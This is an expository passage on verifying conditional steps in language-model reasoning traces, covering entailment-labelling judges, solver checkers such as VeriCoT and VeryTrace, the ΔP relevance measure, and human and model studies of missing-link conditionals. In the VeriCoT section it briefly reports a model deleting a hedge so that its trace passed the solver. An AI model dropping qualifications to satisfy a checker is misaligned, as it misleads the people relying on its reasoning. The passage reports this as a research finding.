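Kohli and colleagues show a model judge one or two earlier statements and one proposed conclusion. They hide the rest of the trace unless they are testing the conclusion against it. They instruct the judge to treat the premise as the only information available, and to ignore both the words it shares with the conclusion and whether the conclusion would be a reasonable way to continue. The judge then picks one of four labels.

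| Label | Meaning | Premise | Proposed conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The premise establishes the conclusion | The power was out for six hours | The power was out |
| Implied | The premise gives real but weaker support | The power was out for six hours | The ice cream softened |
| Neutral | The premise gives too little support | The freezer is serviced yearly | The café opened on time |
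| Contradiction | The two cannot both be true | The power stayed on all night | The power was out for six hours |

The labels are directed, so swapping the two statements can change the label. "The power was out for six hours" establishes that the power was out, but "The power was out" does not establish that it was out for six hours. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer "neutral" when a conclusion turns one possible case into a general claim, which should catch some omitted cases.

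Older labelling schemes have no "implied" label. Kohli and colleagues added it because so much everyday reasoning goes from evidence to a plausible explanation, but it creates a problem for conditional steps. "The ice cream is soft" suggests a power cut, so a judge who follows the instructions could reasonably label step (2) "implied". Step (1) deserves the same label, although its probability is 0.9 and that of step (2) is only 0.32. To catch reversed conditionals, a checker would have to follow up every "implied" label by asking how likely the consequent is and what else could explain the evidence.

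After the labelling, a program works backwards from each segment of the trace. It looks for a set of earlier segments that entails or implies the segment, then checks that each of those segments is supported in the same way, all the way back to the question. "Implied" links count only when the nearest premise is at most two segments away. A segment passes if the program finds a complete path. This shows only that the trace is internally coherent, so a segment that follows from a false premise can still pass.

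Kohli and colleagues tested the final verdicts on 916 segments of mathematics and 305 segments about 40 real cases in paediatric urology, which two physicians had marked. The table gives the results for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Segments | Method | Good segments accepted | Bad segments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Direct judgement | 96.4% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics | Labels and search | 52.9% | 78.8% |
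| Urology | Direct judgement | 95.0% | 20.7% |
| Urology | Labels and search | 52.5% | 64.1% |

Kohli and colleagues summarise each row with a score that penalises judges that do much better on good segments than on bad ones, or the reverse. On urology that score rises from 0.340 to 0.577, which overstates the improvement, because the labelling method made this model much stricter but hardly any better at telling good segments from bad. The percentage of good segments accepted and the percentage of bad ones caught add up to 115.7 with direct judgement and 116.6 with the labelling method, compared with 100 for a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly, reached 130.7 on the same cases.

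The physicians also had a slightly different task from the program. They judged whether a statement was clinically sound, while the program checked whether earlier text supported it. In one case, a physician accepted the remark that an emergency was unlikely, but the program found no support for it in the trace, and both could be right. The test also doesn't show how often the individual labels are correct.

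### Translating the step for a solver

A solver avoids the leniency of a model judge, but someone first has to turn the step into a formula. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe software that does this for a whole trace. For each step, it runs the following procedure:

1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some". If several attempts fail, the software marks the step untranslatable.
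2. The solver Z3 checks whether the statements accepted so far contradict the step. If they do, the software records a contradiction.
3. The solver checks whether those statements entail the step. If they do, the step passes.
4. If neither is the case, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The software discards any that conflict with what it has accepted and tries again. If the step still doesn't follow, the software marks it ungrounded.

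A model judge can then review the added premises.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a boy called Charlie. The trace begins with two facts, that he was born in 2005 and that he lives with his parent Bob, and the software finds both in the question. The next step is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Then comes the conditional that if a child is 18 or younger and lives with a parent, the child qualifies for benefits. The source document sets the limit at under 21, which covers everyone aged 18 or younger, so the solver accepts the step. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies needs no further premises.

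The example also shows how easily people confuse "unproven" with "contradicted". Feng and colleagues say that if the trace had claimed Charlie was at most 15, the software would report a conflict with the premise about ages. But that premise only limits his age to at most 18, so he could still be 15 or younger. The solver would find the claim unproven, and the correct label would be "ungrounded".

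For step (2) of the café trace, the software would look for a premise that makes the inference work, such as "ice cream softens only when the power fails". For step (3), it would need something like "cafés whose freezers are serviced yearly open on time". Adding such premises turns an invalid inference into a valid one with a bad premise. This helps if somebody reads the premises, because the flaw is much easier to see when written out. But if the model judge accepts them, both steps pass.

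The table shows how much the results depend on these additions. A trace is marked "passed" if the software accepted every step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the traces and translated them.

| Questions | Passed without added premises | Passed with added premises | Correct answers, all traces | Correct answers, passed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rule puzzles) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
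| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| SARA (US tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

Hardly any traces state everything they rely on, even on puzzles that supply every rule. Passing the check is good evidence of a correct answer on the puzzles but weak evidence on the biomedical questions, because only about 86 traces passed there and the difference in accuracy amounts to two or three answers. Feng and colleagues measured success by final answers, so these figures don't measure how often the verdict on an individual step was right.

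Researchers also sent failed traces back to the model with the solver's error reports. On ProofWriter, the share of traces that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. In a tax law example, the software could not translate the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because its logic cannot express possibility. The model deleted the remark, and the trace passed. Training a model to pass this check could therefore teach it to drop its hedges.

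*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses machines only for the parts of the check that suit them. One model lists the question's facts, assumptions and constraints without seeing the trace, so the trace's mistakes can't lead it to leave out a constraint. Another model then rewrites the trace as a sequence of typed steps. A *compute* step contains a formula that a program can run, an *assume* step brings in a premise from the question, a *deduce* step makes an inference, and a *conclude* step gives the answer.

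The software checks that no step relies on a later one, that the constraints hold throughout, and that each calculation gives the stated result. Suppose the café trace had included a calculation that a freezer at −18 °C, warming by 2 °C an hour without power, reaches −6 °C after six hours. A program could confirm the arithmetic. Deciding whether ice cream is soft at −6 °C requires a deduction, and VeryTrace gives deductions to a model judge. The judge receives the premises, the claim and the name of a rule, such as modus ponens or transitivity. A catch-all rule called direct deduction covers any deduction that fits no other rule, which would include modus tollens.

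A model judge will end up checking most conditional steps outside mathematics. Programs handled 80.7% of the checks on calculations for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but only 2.8% for CLUTRR, a test of working out how people in a story are related.

When a check fails, the software prompts the model to repair its trace. With the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, this raised accuracy from 83.3% to 90.0% on AIME (from 25 to 27 of 30 problems) and from 60.3% to 89.3% on robot route planning. Accuracy on CLUTRR rose from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a simpler method in which the model generates its own verification questions reached 70.3%. Replacing the mechanical checks with model judgements lowered accuracy by about seven points on AIME and by less than two on CLUTRR, so most of the benefit on CLUTRR must come from something other than mechanical checking.

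Zhong and colleagues also tested the checker by itself on grade-school mathematics from ProcessBench. It accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. Both error rates are low, but grade-school arithmetic is the kind of material a program checks best.

### What solvers do with an everyday "if"

Solvers normally read "if" as the material conditional, and this causes trouble even when the translation looks faithful.

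Everyday conditionals have exceptions. A match will light if you strike it, but not necessarily if you soak it in water first. On the material reading, adding a condition to the antecedent can never make a true conditional false. The Charlie example relies on this to go from "under 21" to "18 or younger", which is safe because the rule as stated has no exceptions. Step (1) does have exceptions. A solver that treated it as a strict rule would also accept "if the power was out for six hours and the freezer was full of dry ice, the ice cream would soften". We could add the dry ice to the rule, but nobody can list every exception. Holliday and colleagues found that models mostly rejected inferences like the one about the soaked match, so a model judge may be the better choice here.

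Conditionals inside conditionals can mislead both models and solvers. Suppose that only a power cut (probability 0.80), an open door (0.15) or a broken thermostat (0.05) could have softened the ice cream. Then it is certain that if it wasn't the door, then if it wasn't the power, it was the thermostat. The probability that it wasn't the door is 0.85, so that is likely too. Modus ponens seems to give "if it wasn't the power, it was the thermostat". But the door is three times as likely as the thermostat, so that conditional has a probability of only 0.25. Holliday and colleagues tested models on a sports version of this puzzle, which the philosopher Vann McGee devised. The models that did best on the other patterns all accepted the inference when they had to answer immediately, and most of them still accepted it surprisingly often after reasoning in writing. Diagnosis by elimination often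 takes this form, so the pattern is worth checking for in real traces.

The most serious problem is that, on the material reading, a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. Once a trace has established that the power stayed on, a solver will accept "if the power was out, the ice cream turned to gold". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) classes this inference as formally valid but typically rejected in everyday reasoning.

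Before testing whether the consequent follows, the checker can add the antecedent to the premises and use the solver to test whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the solver would accept any consequent, so the checker should treat the step as a counterfactual or as part of a proof by contradiction. Checking the premises without the antecedent isn't enough, because "the power stayed on" is consistent by itself. VeriCoT tests a conditional as a single formula, so a step whose antecedent contradicts the premises would pass. Adding the antecedent doesn't help detect valid steps whose antecedent and consequent are unrelated, which need a separate test.

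### What a failed check usually means

A step can fail because the inference is bad, a premise is missing, or the translation into logic is wrong. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, measured how often each happens in P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with solutions written by people. Each step of a solution cites the premises it relies on. o3-mini translated the steps into logic, with instructions to preserve mistakes, and Z3 checked whether each step followed from its cited premises.

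Of the 1,305 steps that reached the solver, 230 failed. Ansari and Liza retested those with all the premises of the problem, then examined the remaining failures by hand.

| Reason for failure | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The cited premises were incomplete or mismatched | 191 | 83% |
| The person reasoned badly | 21 | 9% |
| The model mistranslated the step | 11 | 5% |
| The dataset's formal version of a premise was wrong | 7 | 3% |

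In a typical case of a missing premise, the conclusion was that some German politician had sat in two parliaments. The only premise cited was that Heinrich Schmidt had sat in both, and the premise that he was a German politician was left out. In an example of bad reasoning, the premise was that a Harry Styles song was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that the song was not from the 12th century. This is true but doesn't follow, because the premise would also hold if the song were from the 12th century but not classical music that Max listens to.

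The table probably understates how much trouble translation causes. Ansari and Liza first discarded every problem whose formal version did not yield the recorded answer, which removed 354 of the 763 problems that the software could read. Some of the recorded answers may have been wrong, but in many cases the formal version was plainly at fault, for example because it used two names for the same thing. If one premise uses "soft" and another uses "melted", a solver treats the two as unrelated. Another 143 steps never got a usable translation.

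Steps that pass also deserve some suspicion. Ansari and Liza compared the translations of 50 such steps with the original text. They found that 46 were faithful, three added to what the writer had said, and one changed the meaning.

Models rarely cite their premises as P-FOLIO's writers did, so missing premises are likely to be at least as common a cause of failure in model traces as in P-FOLIO. If rereading the trace reveals no missing premise, the checker should compare the formula with the original sentence before concluding that the inference is invalid.

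## Checking whether the antecedent makes a difference to the consequent

Step (3) of the café trace, "If the freezer is serviced yearly, the café opened on time today", is a missing-link conditional, because its antecedent has no bearing on its consequent. Such a step can pass the checks described so far because its consequent is likely anyway. The café opens on time on 98 mornings in 100, so a checker who supposes that the freezer is serviced yearly and asks whether the café opened on time today will answer "very probably", and will usually be right. A model judge told to ignore everything except the stated premise should call the link neutral, but it is hard to set aside the knowledge that cafés usually open on time.

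Many missing links are harder to spot than this one. One example is "If the patient is under 50, the cold will clear up within two weeks." Most colds clear up that quickly whatever the patient's age, but the sentence sounds like medical reasoning and its prediction will usually come true. To find the flaw, a checker has to ask what would happen if the antecedent were false.

### Comparing two probabilities

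The checker needs two estimates, P(B|A) and P(B|not-A). The difference measure subtracts one from the other:

ΔP = P(B|A) − P(B|not-A)

A counts in favour of B if ΔP is positive and against B if ΔP is negative. If ΔP is zero, A makes no difference to B. The table uses the same café figures as before.

| Conditional | P(B\|A) | P(B\|not-A) | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) If the power was out, the ice cream softened | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
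| (2) If the ice cream is soft, the power was out | 0.32 | under 0.01 | about 0.3 |
| (3) If the freezer is serviced yearly, the café opened on time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| If the power was out, the ice cream stayed frozen | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

Step (2) has a positive ΔP even though it is poorly supported. A conditional step therefore has to pass both the ΔP check and the check on whether the consequent follows.

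It is best to ask for the two probabilities in separate prompts, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. It is also best to leave out the word "if", because the judge may look for a connection when it sees that word. Psychologists use a form like "Suppose the power stayed on all night. Under this assumption, how probable is it that the ice cream softened?" The two answers can easily differ by a few points for no good reason, so a small ΔP is only weak evidence that the antecedent makes a difference.

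The negation of A can cover more than one situation. "The power was not out for six hours" covers both a night with no cut and a night with a five-hour cut. A judge who imagines the five-hour cut will give a high P(B|not-A), and step (1) will look weaker than it is. The checker can avoid this by spelling out the alternative. If the trace has already established A, the checker also has to set aside A and everything the model inferred from it before asking the question.

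Douven's condition for an acceptable conditional, described earlier, compares P(B|A) with P(B) rather than with P(B|not-A). The two comparisons are closely related:

P(B|A) − P(B) = P(not-A) × ΔP

The two measures always agree on whether A counts for or against B, but P(B|A) − P(B) shrinks when A is likely. For step (1), this difference is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. In a café where the power failed on 95 nights in 100, it would be only 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, although a power cut would affect the ice cream in the same way. ΔP would be 0.80 in both cafés.

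ΔP also fits people's judgements better than P(B|A) − P(B) does. In *Relevance and Reason Relations* (2017), Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer gave 475 people short everyday scenarios, such as one about a woman who wants to lose weight after a holiday. Participants estimated the probabilities, then rated how relevant A was to B and how strong a reason it gave for or against B. ΔP predicted both ratings. Adding P(B|A) − P(B) did not improve the prediction of relevance and only slightly improved the prediction of reasons. The correlations between ΔP and the ratings were moderate, at a little over 0.5, so ΔP is a useful but incomplete guide to what people mean by relevance.

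### When there is little room for a difference

ΔP can be small even for a strong link if the consequent is likely anyway. Suppose the café also has an old display cabinet, where ice cream softens on 90% of nights with the power on and on 99% of nights with a six-hour cut. ΔP is only 0.09, about a ninth of its value for the main freezer. But it could not have been higher than 0.10, because the ice cream softens on 90% of nights even without a cut.

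In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a correction for this. It divides ΔP by the room that was left for A to have an effect:

corrected ΔP = ΔP / (1 − P(B|not-A))

The corrected figure for the cabinet is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. Out of 100 nights with a power cut, the ice cream would have softened on 90 anyway, and the cut softened it on 9 of the 10 nights when it would otherwise have stayed frozen. The corrected figure for the main freezer is 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89, so a power cut is about equally damaging in both places.

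Cheng's formula comes from a simple model of causes in which b is the probability that something other than A produces B, and w is the probability that A produces B when nothing else does. In this model, P(B|A) = b + (1 − b) × w. Since b is also P(B|not-A), solving for w gives the formula.

That derivation depends on several assumptions. A must be a possible cause of B, so the correction makes no sense for step (2), where soft ice cream is evidence of a power cut, not a cause of one. The other causes must be able to produce B but not prevent it, and they must act independently of A and be equally common with and without it. If power cuts mostly happen during heatwaves, and heat alone can soften the ice cream, the formula will count some of the softening caused by heat as an effect of the cut. Cheng has a separate formula for causes that prevent their effects.

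A more practical problem for checking traces is that the correction magnifies errors in the probabilities, and does so most in the cases where it is most needed. Suppose a judge answers 0.99 and 0.98 to the two questions about step (3), when both answers should have been 0.98. ΔP is 0.01, which is small enough to ignore, but the corrected figure is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, which suggests a fairly strong link where there is none. The correction is reasonable when the probabilities come from a large number of recorded cases. When they are a model's or a person's estimates and both are above about 0.9, neither figure is very informative, and it is better to ask how A could bring about B.

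### Valid steps with an idle antecedent

In mathematics, a step that is certain to be true can still have a missing link. An example is "If n is greater than 2, then n² is not negative", where n is a real number. A solver will accept this step because no real number has a negative square, but for the same reason the antecedent is irrelevant. The consequent has probability 1 whether or not the antecedent is true, so ΔP is zero, and the corrected version is zero divided by zero.

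A solver can check whether the antecedent makes a difference by running a second time without it. If the consequent still follows from the other premises, the antecedent added nothing. For "If n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the solver can't derive the consequent on the second run, because an arbitrary whole number need not be even. The antecedent also makes a difference as measured by ΔP, the probability of the consequent when the antecedent is true minus its probability when the antecedent is false. Every multiple of 4 is even, but only a third of the other whole numbers are, so ΔP is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

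A ΔP of zero doesn't always indicate a defect. One proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n factors it as n × (n + 1) and considers two cases. If n is even, then n² + n is even because its factor n is even. If n is odd, then n² + n is even because its factor n + 1 is even. Both conditionals have a ΔP of zero, since n² + n is always even and a sufficiently strong solver would prove that without either antecedent. Any conditional whose consequent is a theorem will get a zero in the same way. But this proof is good, and each case relies on its antecedent. A checker who gets a zero in a proof should therefore look at whether the reasoning uses the antecedent. The proof about n² + n uses the fact that n is even or odd, whereas nothing about squares of real numbers requires n to be greater than 2.

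Reasoning by cases outside mathematics can produce zeros for a similar reason. In the earlier example, a power cut and an open door each led to the advice to throw the ice cream away. If those are the only two possibilities, neither antecedent changes the advice, but the argument still needs both conditionals.

### How people rate conditionals with no link

*Putting Inferentialism and the Suppositional Theory of Conditionals to the Test* (Skovgaard Olsen, 2017) explains why many experiments could have missed an effect of relevance on how people judge conditionals. These experiments found that the probability people gave to "if A, then B" matched P(B|A), with little sign that relevance mattered. For some years, this evidence suggested that people ignore missing links, which would give a checker less reason to look for them. But one of the experiments used only conditionals with a ΔP between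 0.23 and 0.32, so it never compared linked conditionals with unlinked ones. Another included a ΔP of zero but used artificial facts about a deck of cards, so participants could not draw on what they knew about the world.

Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer (2016), in *The relevance effect and conditionals*, deliberately varied relevance in realistic material. They wrote 12 scenarios, with 12 conditionals for each. In one scenario, Sophia is looking for a Christmas present for her son Tim, who loves dressing up as an orc for roleplaying games. Tim is more likely to be excited about his present if it is part of an orc costume, and less likely if it is a Barbie doll. Whether Sophia regularly wears shoes makes no difference. The researchers also varied how likely the antecedents and consequents were to begin with, so that an unlinked conditional could have a probable or improbable consequent.

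The final sample was 348 people recruited online. Each participant saw one conditional from each scenario. They first estimated P(B|A) by supposing A and judging B, and on the next page they rated the whole sentence. About half (183) rated ordinary conditionals, some for how probable they were and others for how acceptable they would be to say. The two kinds of rating were the same. The table gives the average ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts, and it draws on the full account in Skovgaard Olsen's dissertation.

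| Relation of A to B | Rise in rating per extra point of P(B\|A) | Rating when P(B\|A) is 50% | Rating when P(B\|A) is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supports B | 0.78 | 58% | 97% |
| A counts against B | 0.60 | 33% | 63% |
| A is irrelevant to B | 0.42 | 25% | 46% |

When A supported B, participants' ratings of the conditional stayed close to P(B|A). When A was irrelevant, even participants who were certain that B would be true if A were true rated the conditional only 46% on average. Some participants continued to follow P(B|A) closely in these cases, while others largely disregarded it, so human raters may well disagree about a step like (3).

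The other 165 participants rated sentences of the form "Even if A, then still B". Their ratings followed P(B|A) about equally well in all three conditions, with a rise of 0.78 in each, so irrelevant antecedents probably didn't just confuse people. The researchers suggest that readers assume by default that the antecedent of an "if" sentence is a reason for its consequent, and rate the sentence lower when it isn't. "Even if" doesn't create that expectation. A checker can likewise accept "even if the freezer is serviced yearly, the café will open on time", which is strange but doesn't imply that the service helps.

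The same participants also did a task that Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues reported in 2017. The researchers reminded them how probable they had judged "A and B" to be, and asked how confident they were in "if A, then B" on that basis. If the probability of a conditional is P(B|A), it can't be lower than the probability of "A and B", because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Participants kept to this rule 87% of the time when A supported B, but only 54% of the time when A was irrelevant, below the 62% expected from random answers. Poor arithmetic can't explain the drop, because the same people kept to the rule 76% of the time for irrelevant antecedents when they estimated P(B|A) directly. They seem to have judged the conditional by something other than P(B|A).

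One suggestion was that people object to a change of subject rather than to a missing link. Krzyżanowska, Collins and Hahn (2017), in *Between a conditional's antecedent and its consequent*, tested this with 100 participants. Some read conditionals, while others read the same two statements as consecutive remarks in a conversation. Both groups rated how natural the sentences would be to say, from 1 to 7. The examples in the table all follow "Sophie likes the Alps".

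| Type of second statement | Example | Average rating as a conditional | Average rating as two remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | She will enjoy hiking in the Pyrenees | 5.91 | 5.77 |
| Same topic, no link | Mountaineering can be dangerous | 2.44 | 4.92 |
| Different topic | More people care about animal welfare | 1.37 | 1.48 |

A common topic was almost enough to make two remarks sound natural together, but not nearly enough for a conditional. An automatic check that measures how similar two sentences are would probably still pass most pairs on the same topic. For example, both parts of "If the freezer has a digital display, the ice cream was frozen at closing time" are about freezers and ice cream, but they are no more linked than the parts of step (3).

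### Whether a missing link is an error

People clearly dislike these conditionals, but researchers disagree about whether they are false, which affects how to score them. If step (3) is false, a checker should count it as an error, like a mistake in arithmetic. If it is true but odd to say, the step is unnecessary but not an error.

Douven, Elqayam and colleagues (2019), in *Conditionals and Inferential Connections*, defend the view that a conditional is true only if there is an inferential connection between its parts. Their example is "If Alice and Bob are jogging together again, they have patched things up", said of two friends who recently quarrelled. The friends might be jogging together to discuss business, but the connection doesn't have to be strict, and it is enough that a reconciliation is the best explanation. No such argument leads from a yearly service to the café's opening hours,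 so step (3) would be false on this view. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that the strength of the connection strongly predicted whether participants called a conditional true, false or neither.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Relevance differently affects the truth, acceptability, and probability evaluations*, Skovgaard-Olsen, Kellen and colleagues found that relevance strongly affected how probable and acceptable people judged conditionals to be, but hardly affected whether they called them true. If both parts were true, participants tended to call the conditional true even when the antecedent was irrelevant to the consequent or counted against it. These results may depend more on how participants understood the word "true" than on how they understood conditionals. In *Relevance and Conditionals*, Skovgaard-Olsen points out that nobody knows what participants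 mean by their answers to such questions. They might mean that a sentence fits the facts, or only that nothing contradicts it.

The traditional alternative is that a missing-link conditional is true but breaks the rules of helpful conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers should give as much information as the situation calls for. Someone who knows that the café opened on time should say so, because adding "if the freezer is serviced yearly" weakens the statement for no reason.

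Krzyżanowska (2019), in *What is wrong with false-link conditionals?*, makes a neat objection to Grice's argument by comparing "If dolphins have fins, then they can't breathe under water" with "If dolphins have no gills, then they can't breathe under water". All the parts of both sentences are true, so in both cases the speaker could have said something more informative. Grice's argument should therefore rule out both sentences, but a teacher could perfectly well say the one about gills.

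A more recent version of Grice's idea may be able to explain the dolphin examples. In *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021) describe a speaker who chooses the most informative statement that is probable enough to assert. The speaker can say "B" if P(B) reaches a certain threshold, and "if A, then B" if P(B|A) reaches it. When A is irrelevant to B, the two probabilities are equal, so a speaker who could assert the conditional could have asserted B by itself. A listener who hears the conditional will therefore conclude that B depends on A, and will be surprised if their background knowledge seems to rule that out. The model explains why a conditional sounds odd when A and B are unconnected, without making a connection part of what "if" means. The role of background knowledge could also explain why the gills example sounds better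 than the fins example, since listeners can easily see how breathing might depend on gills.

Krzyżanowska also argues that speakers can't take back the link, though they can usually take back things they have only hinted at. A teacher can say that some students passed the exam and then add that perhaps all of them did. It sounds much worse to say that dolphins can't breathe under water if they have fins, and then add that fins have nothing to do with it. Skovgaard-Olsen, Collins and colleagues, in *Cancellation, Negation, and Rejection*, conclude from four experiments that the link is part of the conventional meaning of "if" but not of the conditions under which the sentence is true. The word "but" works the same way. "She was poor but honest" is true in the same circumstances as "She was poor and honest", but it also conveys a contrast between the two. On this account, step (3) is true even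 though it conveys something false.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter, but a checker can still score the step, because the score depends on whether the trace later uses the link. If nothing later depends on step (3), deleting it leaves the argument exactly as good as before. Failing the whole trace over it therefore seems excessive, and "idle" is a fair label for the step.

Suppose that on another day the café opened late, and the model inferred that the freezer can't have had its yearly service. This is modus tollens, a valid form of argument, and P(B|A) for the conditional is 0.98, but the opening time is not evidence about the freezer. If the probability that the freezer missed its yearly service was 0.2 before the late opening, it is still 0.2 afterwards. The same form of argument gave a conclusion with a probability of 0.99 when it started from step (1). The model would make a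 similar mistake if it advised the owner to book a service so that the café opens on time. These later steps are errors on every theory of "if", and the missing link causes them. A checker can therefore label a missing-link conditional "idle" at first, and change the label to "error" if a later step treats the antecedent as a reason for the consequent.

ΔP shouldn't decide between these labels by itself, partly because it can also be high when the antecedent and consequent are only correlated. For example, a flashing oven clock in the morning makes it more likely that the ice cream is soft, but only because an overnight power cut can cause both.

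### How language models rate the same conditionals

A checker who gives this job to a language model needs to know whether models notice missing links. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (October 2025), Orth, Mondorf and Plank gave the 144 conditionals from the 2016 experiment to four open models from 2024, a small and a large version each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each model rated, from 0 to 100, the probability of B supposing A, the probability of the whole conditional, and the conditional's acceptability.

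The table shows what affected the models' ratings of the whole conditional when the prompt included no examples. The researchers reported their results on a scale centred on zero, and the table converts them to points out of 100.

| Model | Rise in rating per extra point of P(B\|A) | Extra points when A supports B rather than being irrelevant | Average rating when A supports B |
|---|---|---|---|
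| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 30 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 1 | 54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.38 | 26 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.21 | 30 | 66 |

All four models gave higher ratings when P(B|A) was higher. Three of them also responded clearly to relevance, but it made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 70B's ratings once Orth and colleagues accounted for P(B|A).

The large Llama model gave unlinked conditionals almost exclusively low ratings, so this result doesn't show that it accepted missing links. It had probably already given their consequents low probabilities when asked to suppose the antecedent, which left little for relevance to explain. One of the conditionals in this line of research is that if Mark is wearing socks, his TV will be working. A judge who supposes that Mark is wearing socks should still think that his TV probably works. If a model lowers that estimate because the socks are irrelevant,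 a checker will conclude that the consequent is unlikely, when the fault is that the antecedent has nothing to do with it. ΔP might still be accurate, since the model could well give the same low estimate when supposing that Mark is barefoot.

People gave linked conditionals an average rating of 69, compared with 25 for those with irrelevant antecedents and 24 for those whose antecedents counted against the consequent. The models' ratings were close to people's for the last two kinds but mostly too low for linked conditionals, where only Qwen 2.5 72B came near the human average. Larger models weren't reliably more like people. The larger Qwen model was closer to people than the smaller one in its average ratings, but the larger Llama model's ratings responded to relevance much less than the smaller one's. The human averages are a little uncertain, because as few as three people rated some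 conditionals.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt made Llama 3.1 70B much more sensitive to relevance. The extra points it gave for a supporting antecedent rose from 1 to 19, and to 31 when it was also asked to reason in writing. But in most of the models, the examples weakened or reversed a pattern found in people, whose ratings follow P(B|A) most closely when A supports B. Orth and colleagues picked the examples at random, and they suspect that a more balanced set would have avoided this. Such a prompt should probably include linked, unlinked and contrary conditionals, with likely and unlikely consequents for each.

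The probability that a model assigns to the words of the consequent is a poor substitute for asking the model directly, because it depends heavily on the consequent's length and wording. Orth and colleagues found that these probabilities correlated only weakly with the ratings the models gave when asked to suppose the antecedent. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.16, or between 0.22 and 0.33 when only rank order was compared.

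Current models may do considerably better than these four. The researchers also never asked the models for P(B|not-A), which is half of the ΔP calculation, and instead took the relation between A and B from the original dataset. Before relying on a model's ΔP, a checker can ask it for both probabilities on a few dozen conditionals whose links are already known, and see whether ΔP is near zero for the unlinked ones.

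## Judging a conditional step as an argument

Suppose the café owner had also asked about insurance, and the model had written, "If the stock spoiled in a power cut, the insurer should pay." A solver can't prove this step without a complete formal version of the policy, and the owner has no record of similar claims to estimate a probability from. Step (5), "Throw the ice cream away", is even harder to score, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Models often write steps like these when answering questions about law, policy and everyday life. A checker can still judge whether the step gives a good reason, as people do when they hear arguments in court or at a council meeting.

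The study of such arguments is called informal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* traces its rise in the 1970s partly to teachers who found formal logic a poor tool for assessing real arguments. An argument in informal logic still has premises, a conclusion and an inference, but the inference may only make the conclusion plausible. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, point out that informal logic treats strength as a matter of degree, so there can be good arguments on both sides of a question. An argument can also be formally valid without giving anyone a reason to believe its conclusion, as in "The power was out, so the power was out."

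### Writing out the warrant

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts that many researchers still use. The table applies them to step (1), "If the power was out for six hours, the ice cream would soften."

| Part | Role | Step (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the argument is meant to establish | The ice cream softened |
| Data | The facts it starts from | The power was out for six hours |
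| Warrant | The general rule that connects data to claim | A freezer without power for six hours usually gets warm enough to soften ice cream |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | Temperature logs from earlier power cuts |
| Qualifier | How firmly the claim holds | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Exceptions and counterarguments | Unless the freezer has a backup battery |

The antecedent serves as the data and the consequent as the claim, although the model has asserted neither. The trace contains none of the other four parts, so a reader has to supply them. With its warrant stated, the step becomes "If the power was out for six hours, the ice cream probably softened, because a freezer without power for that long usually gets warm enough to soften ice cream."

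A warrant has to be more general than the step it supports. "If this freezer lost power for six hours, this ice cream would soften" only repeats step (1). A checker can try the general version on other cases, such as a full chest freezer or a small display cabinet, and learn something about its limits if it fails there. The tub left on the counter for ten minutes tested the rule behind step (5) in this way.

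The usual criteria for judging the result come from Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair's textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). The premises should be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to justify it. Other theorists have since criticised all three. Blair argues in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that they still have a place, but in "much-modified roles".

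Irrelevant premises can't be sufficient, so step (3), about the freezer service, fails on both relevance and sufficiency. A relevant premise can still be insufficient, as in step (2), which infers a power cut from soft ice cream.

In a conditional step, the acceptability criterion applies to the warrant and the background premises. The antecedent is only a supposition, so it doesn't have to be believable. Someone who is sure that the power stayed on can still agree that six hours without it would have softened the ice cream. A model judge with a standard rubric may penalize a step for an unlikely antecedent, so its instructions should state that this is not a fault.

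### Asking critical questions

Toulmin's parts help a checker see what an argument lacks, but they don't provide a way to test it. Douglas Walton and other argumentation theorists have catalogued common patterns of everyday argument, called schemes, and matched each one with critical questions that can defeat it. Step (1) argues from a cause to its effect, so a checker could ask:

- How well established is the rule about freezers, and does it hold for this kind of freezer?
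- Is the supposed cause specific enough? A fault that cut power only to the lights would not have warmed the freezer.
- Could something have kept the ice cream cold anyway, such as a battery or dry ice?
- Would the effect still be visible in the morning, or could the ice cream have frozen again after the power came back?

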